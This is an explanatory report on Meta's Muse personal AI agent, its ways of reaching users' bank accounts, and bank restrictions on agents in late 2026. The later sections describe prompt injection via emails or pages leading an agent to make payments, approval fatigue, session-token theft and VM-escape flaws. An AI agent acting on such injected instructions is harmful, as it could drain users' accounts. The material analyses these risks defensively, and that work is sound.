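# Meta's Muse agent and the restrictions banks placed on AI agents in October 2026

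## Personal AI agents, Muse, and how outside software reaches a bank account

A personal AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks for one person on websites and in apps. Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, and about six weeks later more than ten million people had set up accounts. In October, large banks in the US and Canada said they were blocking or restricting outside AI agents in customer accounts, and they mentioned Muse most often. The underlying question, which banks had argued over since the first budgeting apps, is how much a bank can know and control when a program accesses an account with the customer's permission.

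### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. Someone who asks one how to cut a phone bill gets advice, maybe a draft letter, and still has to contact the phone company. An agent works in a loop. The software sends the model a request and a view of the current web page, and the model outputs an action, such as a click or text for a form field. The software performs the action and sends back the resulting page. This repeats until the task ends, fails, or reaches a step that needs the user's approval. The boundary is blurry, since many chatbots can now search the web while answering, but the important difference for a bank is that an agent can act on a live site under a customer's name.

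Muse is clearly an agent. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, lists opening a browser, filling in forms and negotiating for the user among its abilities. It also has a file system and a terminal, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026), so it can build small tools as it works. A user can give it a single errand or a loose goal, such as getting a better price for a car, and then close the app. Muse keeps working because it doesn't run on the phone. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, which Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* describes as a cloud-based emulation of a personal computer. Meta calls this machine Muse Secure VM, and the agent's browser also runs on it. Muse contacts the user when something changes or when it needs permission, for instance before it sends an email or buys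 something.

The Straits Times tried Muse in Singapore, and its account appears in AsiaOne's *Meta rolls out Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026). Unprompted, Muse monitored the weather forecast, sent umbrella reminders, and pointed out the visa requirements for a foreign trip it found in the reporter's calendar. It booked a restaurant table without trouble, but failed to cancel the booking because it tried to log in to an account that did not exist on the reservation site. It also recommended a restaurant that had recently closed. The bad recommendation is an ordinary chatbot mistake, but the failed cancellation happened on another company's website and left the reporter with a booking still to cancel.

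Meta's announcement calls Muse the world's first personal AI agent "built for everyone". Fox Business reports that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Blake (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*, calls it essentially Meta's version of SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. Meta's claim to be first rests mostly on Muse's intended audience. OpenClaw and OpenAI's Dots have focused heavily on office work and software development, according to AsiaOne, whereas Muse is a free consumer app that requires no technical experience.

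### Launch, price and spread

At launch Muse was available only in the United States, on iOS, Android and the web. People talk to it in its own app or through WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* compares the interface to a text thread, in which users can name their agent and give it an avatar.

The Muse agent runs on a model called Muse Spark. Meta first released the model in April 2026 and brought out version 1.3 on 2 September, six days before the agent. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said at the time that the update would help pave the way for products such as personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta's announcement of the agent doesn't give the model's version number, and PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, cautions against assuming it was 1.3.

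Muse is free up to a weekly usage limit. In the US, heavier users can pay $20 a month for the Power plan or $100 for the Maximum plan, though Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority. Muse carries no advertising. Ingham (2026) reports in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* that Meta will instead take a fee based on the transactions Muse helps with. Meta therefore has a commercial interest in an agent that can pay for things, beyond any subscription income. Shopping is already the most popular use, cited by a quarter of North American users.

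Canada came second, on 18 September. AsiaOne gives 8 September for both countries, but Blake's report from 18 September cites Meta's post announcing the Canadian release. Muse reached Japan on 23 October, Singapore on 28 October, and Mexico by 9 November. It launched in the UK on 24 November, on iOS, Android, the web and WhatsApp, with support for local shops and travel services, according to Levytam (2026), in *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*. Meta opened Muse to the European Union on 7 December (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*, also lists Australia and Brazil as earlier launches, without dates, and gives the minimum age in the EU as 18.

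On 30 October, before Muse launched in the UK, the country's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The forum's members include the Financial Conduct Authority and the data protection regulator, and the risks they raised included fraud and scams. *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) describes Muse as the first agent product from a Big Tech company in the country and predicts that regulators will watch the rollout carefully.

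Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). By 9 November the total for the two countries had passed 11 million, according to Ingham. That is very fast growth for a product two months old, but the total is still small beside the 3.64 billion people who use at least one of Meta's main apps on an average day. Neither of these two public figures separates people who rely on Muse from people who tried it once, or shows how many had given it access to a bank account.

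### Logging in with the customer's password

Long before AI agents, budgeting apps needed a way to collect a customer's balances from several banks. The simplest was credential sharing, in which the customer gives another person or program the username and password to the account. The app's server uses them to log in to the bank's website. If the bank sends a one-time code to the customer's phone, the app prompts the customer for it. The server then extracts the balances and transactions from the same pages the customer would see, a technique known as screen scraping, and repeats the process the next day.

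The bank receives a valid username and password, and nothing in the login itself identifies the company whose program entered them. The bank also receives technical data, such as the computer's internet address and some details of its browser, and it can study the speed and order of the clicks. It may infer from these that a program is using the account, but they don't show which program it is or what the customer told it to do.

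The bank's ways of limiting the program are just as blunt. A password gives access to everything the customer can do online, so a budgeting app that needs only last month's transactions can also add a payee or change the postal address. The bank could require an extra code before any payment, but customers would then have to enter a code for their own payments too. It could refuse connections from certain internet addresses, but that would stop every program that uses them, including those the bank is willing to allow. The customer can't use the password to shut out just one program either. Changing it shuts out all of them at once, and until then a copy sits on another company's computers, where the bank can't protect it.

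### Connecting through an access token

The alternative keeps the password at the bank. It usually involves a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid that passes bank data to other apps with the customer's consent. Most systems of this type follow a technical standard named OAuth, and the steps run roughly like this:

1. The customer picks a bank inside the app, and the aggregator sends the customer to the bank's own website or banking app.
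2. The customer logs in there, so the password goes to the bank and nobody else.
3. The bank shows a consent page with the name of the company asking and the data it wants. The customer chooses which accounts to include.
4. The bank sends the aggregator a short-lived code. The aggregator returns the code along with proof of its own identity, and the bank issues an access token in exchange.
5. The aggregator attaches the token to every request for data. The bank's server checks that the token is still valid and covers the request, then sends back the data in a fixed format.

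An access token is a revocable digital key that gives an app limited access without the customer's password. Because the aggregator had to register with the bank beforehand, the bank knows which company is requesting data, and often which app the request is for. It can log each request by customer, account and type of data. It can also limit access in ways a password does not allow, such as to one checking account, to viewing transactions without making payments, or to ninety days before the customer must consent again. If something looks wrong, the bank can cancel one token without affecting the customer's password or other apps.

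Once data has left the bank through a token connection, the bank has no technical means of seeing what the app does with it. An aggregator also may not be using a token, because aggregators relied on customers' passwords for years and may still do so where a bank offers no suitable connection. Token access also gives the bank more power over its competitors, since whoever runs the connection can set its terms, including a price. JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid was about such a price.

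### Read-only access, and where Muse fits

Many aggregator connections give read-only access, which lets an app see balances and transactions but not pay, transfer or trade. When the app connects with a token, the bank enforces this limit by rejecting any payment request from the app. However, some connections also share the account and routing numbers. A payment company can use those numbers to request a debit through the ordinary US payment network, so a read-only connection may still provide the information someone needs to move money.

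Muse also has a read-only setting, which AsiaOne says prevents the agent from sending messages, modifying files or making purchases. Axios reports that users can narrow a permission further, to one task, one transaction or a set period. These controls are sensible, but they operate on Meta's side. If Muse logs in to a bank's website with the customer's password, the login carries the customer's full powers, and the bank cannot confirm that a setting in Meta's cloud rules out a transfer.

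Muse logs in to a bank's website with the customer's password. The user can type the password into the browser on the Secure VM, and Meta says that it goes into secure storage where Muse can use it without seeing it. That may well lower the risk of a leaked password, but it doesn't limit what the session can do once it is open. Agents also probably make banks more nervous than the old budgeting apps did. Those apps relied on screen scrapers, which follow a script written in advance, typically to fetch balances, and the script tends to break when the bank redesigns a page. An agent works out its next step from whatever is on the page, so it might press any button the customer could.

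Shopping sites face a similar split. PPC Land describes three ways for Muse to check out, which Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur, found when he inspected its code on launch day. In one, Muse operates a browser and types card details into the shop's form as a person would. The other two exchange structured data through connections to Shopify and Stripe. Kaziukėnas expected most website operators to block agents that browse and thought purpose-built connections would be the lasting solution. The banks' first moves in October fit his prediction about blocking. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), for example, blocked agents from its "authenticated" digital properties, meaning the pages behind the login, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

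### Chronology

- 8 September 2026: Meta launches Muse in the United States.
- 18 September 2026: Muse becomes available in Canada.
- 21 October 2026: Zuckerberg tells analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have set up Muse accounts.
- 23 October 2026: Muse launches in Japan. Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, reports restrictions at major US banks.
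- 28 October 2026: Muse launches in Singapore. RBC and Bank of Montreal (BMO) confirm that they do not let AI agents into online banking.
- 29 October 2026: Lagerquist (2026), in *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents*, reports blocks at four of Canada's biggest banks.
- 24 November 2026: Muse launches in the United Kingdom.
- 7 December 2026: Muse launches in the European Union.

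## What Muse could do with a user's financial accounts

When Muse launched on 8 September, users could give it access to their money in three ways. The Finances feature reads account data through the data aggregator Plaid. The browser can log in to websites, including a bank's, with the user's password. Muse can also pay at a shop's checkout with Link, a digital wallet run by the payment company Stripe. Users set these up separately, so someone can let Muse buy groceries without letting it see a bank balance, or the other way round. In October, banks objected to the browser access, which is the only one of the three that puts Muse inside the bank's own website.

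### The Finances feature

Plaid announced its part in Muse on launch day. *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026) lists balances, transactions, investment holdings, mortgage information "and more" as data a user can share. McGuirk works on AI partnerships at Plaid, so this is the supplier's own description. Plaid passes the data to Muse once the user agrees to share it. Plaid connects to over 12,000 American banks and other financial services, so most US users could probably connect their main account.

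The feature is mainly for advice. With account data, Muse can list the subscriptions a person pays for and add up what they cost, whereas an agent without that data can only tell them to spend less on subscriptions. McGuirk's other examples are adjusting a budget, paying down debt and revisiting an investment strategy. Muse can also bring up these topics unprompted.

McGuirk names four Plaid products behind the Finances feature, all of which supply data. Balance gives the amount in an account, Transactions lists payments in and out, Investments covers holdings, and Liabilities covers debts such as a mortgage. McGuirk doesn't mention Plaid's products for moving money, such as Transfer. The list may be incomplete, since McGuirk introduces it with the word "including", but it is fairly good evidence that the feature was read-only. McGuirk also writes that users can "take action" through their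 conversations with Muse, but doesn't name a payment, a transfer or a trade. That could mean that users act on the advice themselves, or that Muse acts for them through its browser or another app.

The bank sees Plaid's requests for data, but not the conversation in which the user asked Muse whether they could afford a new sofa. JPMorgan Chase was willing to accept this arrangement while it refused agents that used customers' banking credentials. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that a spokesperson said the bank supported customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers.

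Users can end the connection in Plaid Portal, a website where they manage the apps that receive their data. They select the app, then the bank they want to disconnect. According to Plaid's *How do I disconnect my financial accounts from an app*, this only stops future sharing. The app may keep the data it already has, and users have to ask its owner, which for Muse is Meta, to delete it. Meta says people can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, but doesn't explain in its launch announcement whether that would erase data such as a year of card transactions.

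Plaid said it had never seen such an active connector (the link between Muse and an outside service), according to *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, a summary of Meta's October earnings call by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The remark suggests heavy traffic in account data, but it doesn't include the number of users or show what they did with the answers.

### Logging in through the browser

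Many websites have no official interface that lets outside software carry out a customer's instructions. Muse can use its browser on those sites with a login the user supplies, according to tbreak, a technology site that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Banks let aggregators collect data, but they usually offer no approved connection that a customer's personal agent could use to pay a bill from inside the bank's site.

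The user therefore supplies a username and password, plus any one-time code the bank sends. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* describes the same process on Amazon, just after launch. The tester had to share an Amazon login through a secure link before Muse could look at past orders. Gmail and Google Calendar each had a separate authorization page instead. One of the review's main complaints was that the setup took longer than the errand would have.

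At launch, Meta promised support for 1Password, a password manager, so that Muse could use logins people had already saved. Someone who keeps a bank password there might then be able to let Muse use it without typing it again. This could be safer than copying a password by hand, but it also removes a moment when the user might wonder whether Muse needs access to the account at all.

Once logged in, Muse has access to the same pages and buttons as the customer. On a typical US bank's website, these let the customer move money between accounts, pay other people and schedule bill payments. If the same login covers a brokerage account, the customer can also buy and sell shares. Axios reports that the browser is visible, so the user can watch Muse work. Most people presumably won't watch for long, since they use Muse to free themselves to do something else.

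If Muse schedules a payment, the bank receives the same instruction it would receive from the customer's laptop, but it comes from a computer in Meta's cloud. The bank can still ask for another code when someone adds a payee, refuse a transfer above a daily limit, or end the session. In October 2026, some large banks blocked agents from logging in.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told analysts on 21 October that the company expected agents to stop working through every site as a person would. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta wanted them to deal with companies' own agents instead. In the meantime, a customer who wanted Muse to do something on a bank's website had to let it log in.

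### Would Muse move money inside a bank's website?

A browser that can fill in a hotel booking form can also fill in a transfer form, but it is unclear whether Meta designed Muse to refuse. Meta doesn't mention bank transfers, bill payments or trading in its launch announcement. It says Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase". A $5,000 transfer is surely at least as sensitive as an email, so Muse would probably ask first. The announcement contains no rule against making a transfer that the user has approved.

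Early publicity was mostly about tracking money and spending less of it. Hours before launch, Android Authority's *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (2026) reported from an App Store listing that Muse might connect to bank accounts and card providers, track expenses, and suggest subscriptions to cancel. The listing's screenshots showed Muse asking for approval before it spent money. The Paypers, a payments trade publication, included adjusting a budget and negotiating a bill among the longer-term goals users could set. Muse could help with any of these without making a transfer.

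Meta's Alexandr Wang then promoted a #MuseMoneyChallenge, in which people asked Muse to find them $1,000 in savings. Participants reported finding cheaper insurance, forgotten subscriptions and unused gift cards, though many of the early examples came from Meta employees. The reviewer in TechRadar's *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000* saved $35. Finding a forgotten subscription requires a list of transactions, and people usually cancel on the subscription company's website, so neither step usually requires the bank's payment pages.

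In September, the New York Times reporter Eli Tan connected Muse to bank accounts and email and used it constantly for two weeks. *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent* (Tan, 2026) mentions ordering groceries, scheduling meetings and setting fantasy football lineups among dozens of tasks. None of those three requires Muse to do anything on a bank's website. PYMNTS also tried Muse that month, asking it to reorder toilet paper on Amazon, order a Domino's pizza and book a table through Resy, and those errands didn't require it either. Tan's bank connection and the failed pizza order therefore don't show that Muse moved money or that it would have refused to.

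On launch day, Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, warned that agents like Muse could "even deplete bank accounts" with little input from their users. Her statement, quoted by Fast Company Middle East, described a risk rather than an incident.

Transfers, bill payments and trades inside a bank's website were technically possible if the bank let Muse in. Meta didn't advertise these uses in its launch announcement, and the evidence here doesn't show whether Muse would have carried them out, or for what amounts. According to Hong, Meta declined to comment when Fortune asked whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks blocked agents. Meta could have pointed to the Plaid connection, which doesn't require Muse to log in to a bank. But companies decline to comment for many reasons, so the refusal is weak evidence of how Meta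 built the product.

### Paying with Link

Stripe's Link saves customers' payment details so that they don't have to enter them at every shop. Stripe announced on launch day that US consumers could connect their Link accounts to Muse. Muse can check out with the user's saved payment method at the more than one million businesses that accept Link. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card number that works only for the approved purchase. In both cases the user approves the total in the chat, and Stripe says that Muse has no access to the underlying payment details.

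The user connects a Link account and approves each purchase, but doesn't have to give Muse a bank password. Muse doesn't log in to online banking, and it can't use the card to look up a balance, move savings or sell shares. The bank may see a charge on the customer's card, but it may be unable to tell that an agent chose the item unless Stripe or the shop passes on extra information. A shop that copies a single-use card's number shouldn't be able to charge the card again.

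Purchases through Link could still fail. In the PYMNTS test, Muse turned to Link for payment, but none of the three errands was completed. The tester then reordered the toilet paper directly on Amazon in under 30 seconds. Three errands in a new product's first days are a small sample, and Tan had a much better experience with the groceries.

Meta's figures from six weeks later suggest that plenty of purchases did go through. Zuckerberg told analysts that the average purchase was over $200. Osmonbekov reports that demand in the first week was so high that Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits, though Zuckerberg didn't say by how much. The average purchase size doesn't show how often checkout failed, and some of the spending may have gone through other checkouts, since Muse could also type a card number into a shop's form. But by October people were clearly spending money through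 Muse, and they could do so without giving it their bank password.

Meta also has a financial reason to prefer checkout over transfers between accounts, because it plans to earn its fee from sales. Link's protections are for shoppers too. Meta lists free coverage for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, but this coverage isn't designed for money sent to the wrong person.

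Meta also said at launch that support for Shop Pay, the checkout service of the e-commerce company Shopify, was coming soon. On 18 September, *How Shopify and Meta are diving deeper into banking* (Adams, 2026) covered the two companies' partnership on Muse. Four days later, PayPal said it had partnered with Meta to let people check out through Muse at PayPal merchants worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026). These partnerships would let Muse pay in more places, but the ability to check out doesn't give it unrestricted access to a bank account.

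### Email, phone calls and accounting software

Muse can also get some financial information from a user's email. A user who connects Gmail may have years of bank and card statements in it, and Android Authority suggested before launch that Muse might track expenses from those. If so, Muse could still get some of the user's financial data after a bank cuts off its data connection. Statements in an inbox are less current than a live feed, but they would be enough to find most subscriptions.

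Muse can also make phone calls. It called Tan's dental insurer, gave the member number, answered a security question and waited on hold before connecting Tan to a representative. Many banks have phone lines that work in much the same way, so a bank that blocks agents from its website might also have to consider its call centre. However, the call to the insurer doesn't show that Muse would try to make a payment by phone.

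Small businesses got another option on 6 October, when Intuit added Muse to QuickBooks, its accounting software. The aim was to give entrepreneurs quick access to financial services and payments, according to *How Meta's Muse aids Intuit's push into small business banking* (Adams, 2026). In QuickBooks, Muse works within software that a business may already use for its finances, unlike when a consumer gives it a bank password.

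### Paying a $180 electricity bill

Suppose a user asks Muse to pay a $180 electricity bill due on Friday. This example shows how much the choice of route matters.

With only the Finances feature, Muse can check whether the user has enough money to cover a bill. Say the checking account holds $640, and past transactions show that $500 in rent goes out on Thursday. That leaves $140 for Friday's $180 electricity bill, so the account will be $40 short. Muse can warn the user and point out that last month's bill was only $120. It can't pay the bill, so the bank sees only a data request from Plaid.

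The browser gives the user two options. One is to let Muse log in to the electricity company's website, where the user may already have a card or bank account on file. Muse opens the bill, checks the amount, asks for approval and submits the payment. The bank receives an ordinary charge or debit from the electricity company, and Muse never visits the bank's website.

The other option is to let Muse log in to the bank and use its bill-payment page. Muse finds the electricity company among the saved payees, or adds it, which may prompt the bank to send the user a code. It then enters the amount, picks an account and a date, and submits the form. Muse might choose a payee with a similar name, type $1,800 instead of $180, or submit the form twice because the page froze. The login also gives Muse access to the savings account and every other payee on the list, though the user only wanted to make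 a single $180 payment.

Stripe's announcement covers shopping and doesn't mention utility bills, but its general description suggests how Muse would pay a $180 electricity bill with Link. Muse would go to the electricity company's payment page and enter the customer number from the bill. Some utilities add a fee for card payments. If the fee were $3, the user would have to approve $183 in the chat, and Link would then either use the saved payment method or issue a single-use card for that purchase. Muse could still enter the wrong customer number and pay a stranger's bill, but the approved total should limit the loss to $183. Muse couldn't pay this way if the company didn't accept Link or cards.

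The user has little reason to hand over a bank password just for the bill. But covering the $40 shortfall from savings takes a transfer, which neither Plaid's data connection nor Link can make. Either Muse would need to log in to the bank, or the user would have to spend a minute making the transfer themselves.

The table below lists an action as "possible" if a customer can do it on the bank's website and Meta's launch announcement doesn't rule it out for Muse, whether or not anyone has seen Muse do it.

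| Route | See accounts | Spend | Transfer | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances feature, through Plaid | Yes: balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage data | No payment product named | No transfer product named | No trading product named |
| Browser, logged in to the bank | Possible: whatever the customer can see | Possible, through the bill-payment page | Possible | Possible, if the login includes a brokerage account |
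| Checkout with Link | No | Yes, after the user approves the total | No | No |

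## How Muse stores passwords and asks for approval

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that its AI model would make mistakes and that attackers would sometimes trick it. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described the design in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) on launch day, 8 September, so this is Meta's own account. Most of the safeguards are outside the model. They keep passwords away from it and check what it sends to the internet.

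### Inside the Secure VM

Each user's Secure VM has a sealed compartment, which Sheasha calls the runtime cell. It holds the agent software, the user's working files and the tools Muse runs. The cell has its own file system and a restricted network connection, and even its administrator account has no special powers outside it. Sentinel and the stored passwords are elsewhere on the VM, outside the cell. Meta separated them because the cell has to process unvetted material, such as web pages and incoming email. If something in that material takes over the agent, it should still be unable to open the password store or switch off Sentinel.

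Muse sends limited data out of the VM for inference (the step in which the model produces its next output) and for telemetry (the technical reports Meta collects on how the system is running). Meta's announcement describes the browser as part of the Secure VM, but according to XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, the browser can run outside it in some cases. A bank password typed into that browser may therefore pass through Meta systems outside the user's VM.

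### From proposal to approval

Suppose the user who was $40 short for Friday's electricity bill tells Muse to email the landlord and ask whether Thursday's rent can wait until Monday. Meta gives sending an email as an example of a sensitive action, so this request should go through the full process.

Muse writes the message inside the cell and proposes to send it through its Gmail connector. Sentinel compares the proposal with the permissions the user has set. According to Axios, it can then allow the action, block it, or send it to the user for approval. If the user let Muse read mail but not send it, Sentinel should block the message. If sending needs approval, the user sees a request and the email is held until they answer. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, says Sentinel matches whatever leaves the VM to an existing policy, so a user who had already given broad permission to send email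 might not be asked to approve this message.

A $40 transfer from savings on the bank's website would be harder for Sentinel to judge. A connector's request shows what the action is, such as sending a message to a particular address. In the browser, Muse clicks a button and the site receives a form. The bank's balance and transfer pages are usually on the same website, so a rule that only controls access to the site couldn't allow balance checks while blocking transfers. Sentinel would have to work out what the button does, or Muse would have to flag the transfer as sensitive. Relying on Muse to flag it would leave the decision to the model, which Meta assumes may be under attack.

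### Using a password without seeing it

When a user connects a service, the VM saves the password or access token in a separate store outside the cell. Muse can ask to use a credential in that store but can't read it. Sentinel puts the real token into a request just before the request leaves the machine (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). Until then, Muse works with a stand-in, which Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, calls a surrogate token.

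In the rent example, Muse's request to Gmail would contain only the stand-in. Sentinel checks the request and swaps in the real token, so Gmail receives an ordinary request from an authorized app. Someone who tricked Muse into revealing everything in its cell would get the stand-in, which should be useless anywhere else.

Website passwords also go into secure storage and follow the same principle. At the next login, a program other than the model presumably fills in the password field, much as a password manager does for a person. The bank's website still receives the real password.

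An attacker who misleads Muse after the login can't copy the password for later use, but may be able to use the account without it while the session is open.

### What the audit trail records

Meta promises users an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. A user who sees a $1,800 bill payment scheduled for Friday, for example, can cancel it on Thursday. If Muse has already paid the wrong payee, the audit trail can show the mistake but can't recover the money.

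Meta's launch announcement doesn't specify whether the trail includes the pages and messages Muse read before it acted. These could matter a great deal after a prompt injection. The resulting payment might look like any other in the list, while the instruction to make it would be in an email Muse had read a few minutes earlier.

### A misunderstood instruction

A user might ask Muse to pay a friend "the usual amount", meaning $40, and Muse might find an old $400 payment and prepare another for that amount. Hiding the password and isolating the cell don't prevent this mistake, because Muse is using access that the user gave it. The main safeguard is the approval request, if it shows the amount and the payee. Narrow permissions also help, because Muse can't repeat the mistake next week if the user has allowed only one transaction.

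Some errors would still get through because a permission already covers them or because the approval request doesn't show the detail that is wrong. For example, a request could show the right payee and amount but omit the account the money would come from, which could be the wrong one. Sheasha admits that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but expects the safety systems to make them much rarer and less damaging. Sheasha made that forecast on launch day, although Meta staff had been using Muse since early 2026. Sheasha also admits that letting it run unattended with their inboxes and calendars hadn't always gone as planned.

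### Prompt injection

A model receives both the user's request and a web page's contents as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which text to follow. In a prompt injection, an agent wrongly treats text on a page or in a message as an instruction. A chatbot that makes this mistake may give a bad answer, but an agent may send a file or make a payment.

Meta trained the main model to be aware of prompt injection, and separate models and classifiers outside the cell inspect its inputs and outputs. If they miss an attack, the isolated cell and hidden credentials should limit what the attack can reach, and Sentinel can refuse the resulting action or ask the user about it.

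These protections don't make Muse immune to attacks. Mathrubhumi reports that tests before launch found weaknesses and that attacks occasionally got past the guardrails. "Occasionally" could mean one attempt in ten or one in ten thousand, and the difference matters a lot for an agent with access to someone's savings.

Meta says it expects attacks and built the system to limit the damage. On launch day, it also let anyone join its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting security flaws. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. The size of the reward suggests that the company takes the problem seriously and thinks such attacks are possible, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

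The hardest case is an injected instruction for something the user has already allowed or that looks routine. On a bank's website, the resulting payment would come from a properly logged-in session. If Sentinel sent the payment to the user for approval, the user would have to notice that something was wrong to stop it.

### Approving without reading

Meta's executives told Axios they were mindful that asking about every small action can lead users to approve by reflex. If Muse asked for approval 30 times a day and one request a month was wrong, the user would have to notice one bad request among about 900, with almost no practice at refusing.

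Meta tries to limit the number of approval requests by asking about sensitive actions and letting standing permissions cover others. This probably makes people read the remaining requests more carefully, but each standing permission removes a chance to catch a mistake. Spending limits can reduce the loss from a careless approval. For example, a single-use card from Link prevents a shop from charging more than the approved total, though it won't help if that total was wrong. Whether tapping "approve" legally authorizes a payment is a separate question.

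Approval also works only if the right person gives it. On 17 September, Meta released a Muse app for Mac computers. Four days later, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw that let malware already on the Mac steal the token used to control the agent. Columbus reports that Wardle used a hijacked session to find the location of a linked iPhone. The attack took over the app that users control Muse with, so it left the protections in Meta's cloud intact. Someone with the token could benefit from a stored bank password without seeing it, and might also be able to answer approval requests.

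Meta fixed the app within a day. Meta executive David Singleton pointed out that the attack wasn't a remote exploit, since it required software already running on the user's computer. Wardle confirmed the fix but noted that attackers can trick people into running such software. The requirement narrows the risk, but malware on home computers is not rare.

### Theft or a leak at Meta

Meta keeps users' VMs separate, so breaking into one shouldn't expose the others. Within each VM, the password store is outside the cell. Hiding passwords from the model doesn't protect them from someone who reaches that part of the VM, so the boundary around the VM matters as much as the one around the cell.

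Meta reportedly planned to release Muse in April but delayed it for security work, and some urgent work remained at the end of August. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes several flaws that Meta's engineers found in the weeks before release. Some could have allowed a VM escape, in which a program breaks out of its virtual machine and reaches the system that runs it or other users' machines. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases, according to a Meta source and internal documents. The problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg.

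According to an internal post of 18 September, the repair effort began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Meta launched Muse on 8 September, so some of the work probably continued after people had started using it. The teams gave agents access to fewer parts of Meta's systems and restricted their network connections.

Koebler's anonymous source called the results "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. The internal post supports the account of a rushed repair, but the breach prediction comes only from this source. Koebler also notes that a late security push isn't unusual before a major launch. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was "proud of the work we've done to make it safe, secure and private". Meta's bug bounty page describes a break in the boundary around a user's agent as a "first-class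 security risk" and lists the top reward, $300,000, for a VM escape.

Another flaw emerged after launch. According to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), an outside researcher found a way for an attacker to access a user's VM, including emails and files. Meta initially rated the flaw third-highest on a five-point severity scale. Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse, but it's unclear from the report whether it had also fixed the flaw. Meta didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

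*Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 20 October that Meta had suspended the feature after a leak in which researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations, some of which included internal company documents. A strong boundary around the VM does little to protect a conversation that has left it. Reports of restrictions at major US banks followed three days later, though the timing alone doesn't show that the leak prompted them.

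### Has Confidential VM arrived?

Isolating users from one another doesn't stop Meta from accessing their data. At launch, Meta promised a later version called Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole VM, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. It said that "not even Meta" would then be able to access the data. This implies that Meta can technically access it in the current version, although that isn't evidence that its staff read people's files.

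For now, Meta has responded to privacy worries mostly with policies, which can bind its staff but won't stop a thief who gets the same access. It says it doesn't share conversations or VM data with its advertising systems, and that users can opt out of having their interactions train its models. Axios reports that Meta can use queries to its models unless the user turns this off.

Meta promised Confidential VM and told Axios it aimed to release it before the end of 2026, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December. If it works as described, it should greatly reduce what someone inside Meta or an intruder could read. Because the model can run outside the user's VM, Meta would also have to protect data there. Encryption wouldn't prevent misunderstood instructions or careless approvals, or stop injected instructions from reaching Muse.

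### Why a bank can't rely on these safeguards

Like the read-only setting, all these safeguards run on Meta's side. When Muse submits a transfer, the bank doesn't receive the user's permission settings, Sentinel's decision or the user's answer to an approval request. A transfer the customer checked carefully can look the same to the bank as one that a prompt injection started and the customer approved without reading. Other companies face the same problem when Muse logs in to their sites, and Amazon complained about the stored credentials.

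The audit trail doesn't fill this gap, because Meta gives it to the user. Columbus looked for an equivalent that corporate security teams could use to monitor employees' agents, but found no administrator's console or way to export audit records to their systems, either in Meta's launch documentation or in the product VentureBeat tested. Meta didn't respond to VentureBeat before publication. A bank is in a weaker position than an employer because it doesn't control the customer's computer or choice of agent. It could ask the customer for the record after a disputed payment, but the money may be gone by then.

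A bank would also struggle to keep its knowledge of Muse current. Sheasha describes the system at launch and expects Meta to change it as threats change. That is good security practice, but any outside assessment can quickly go out of date. On 13 October, Pogorelec (2026) was already covering a newer family of models in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. If Muse moved to those models, a bank that had managed to test the September version would have to test it again.

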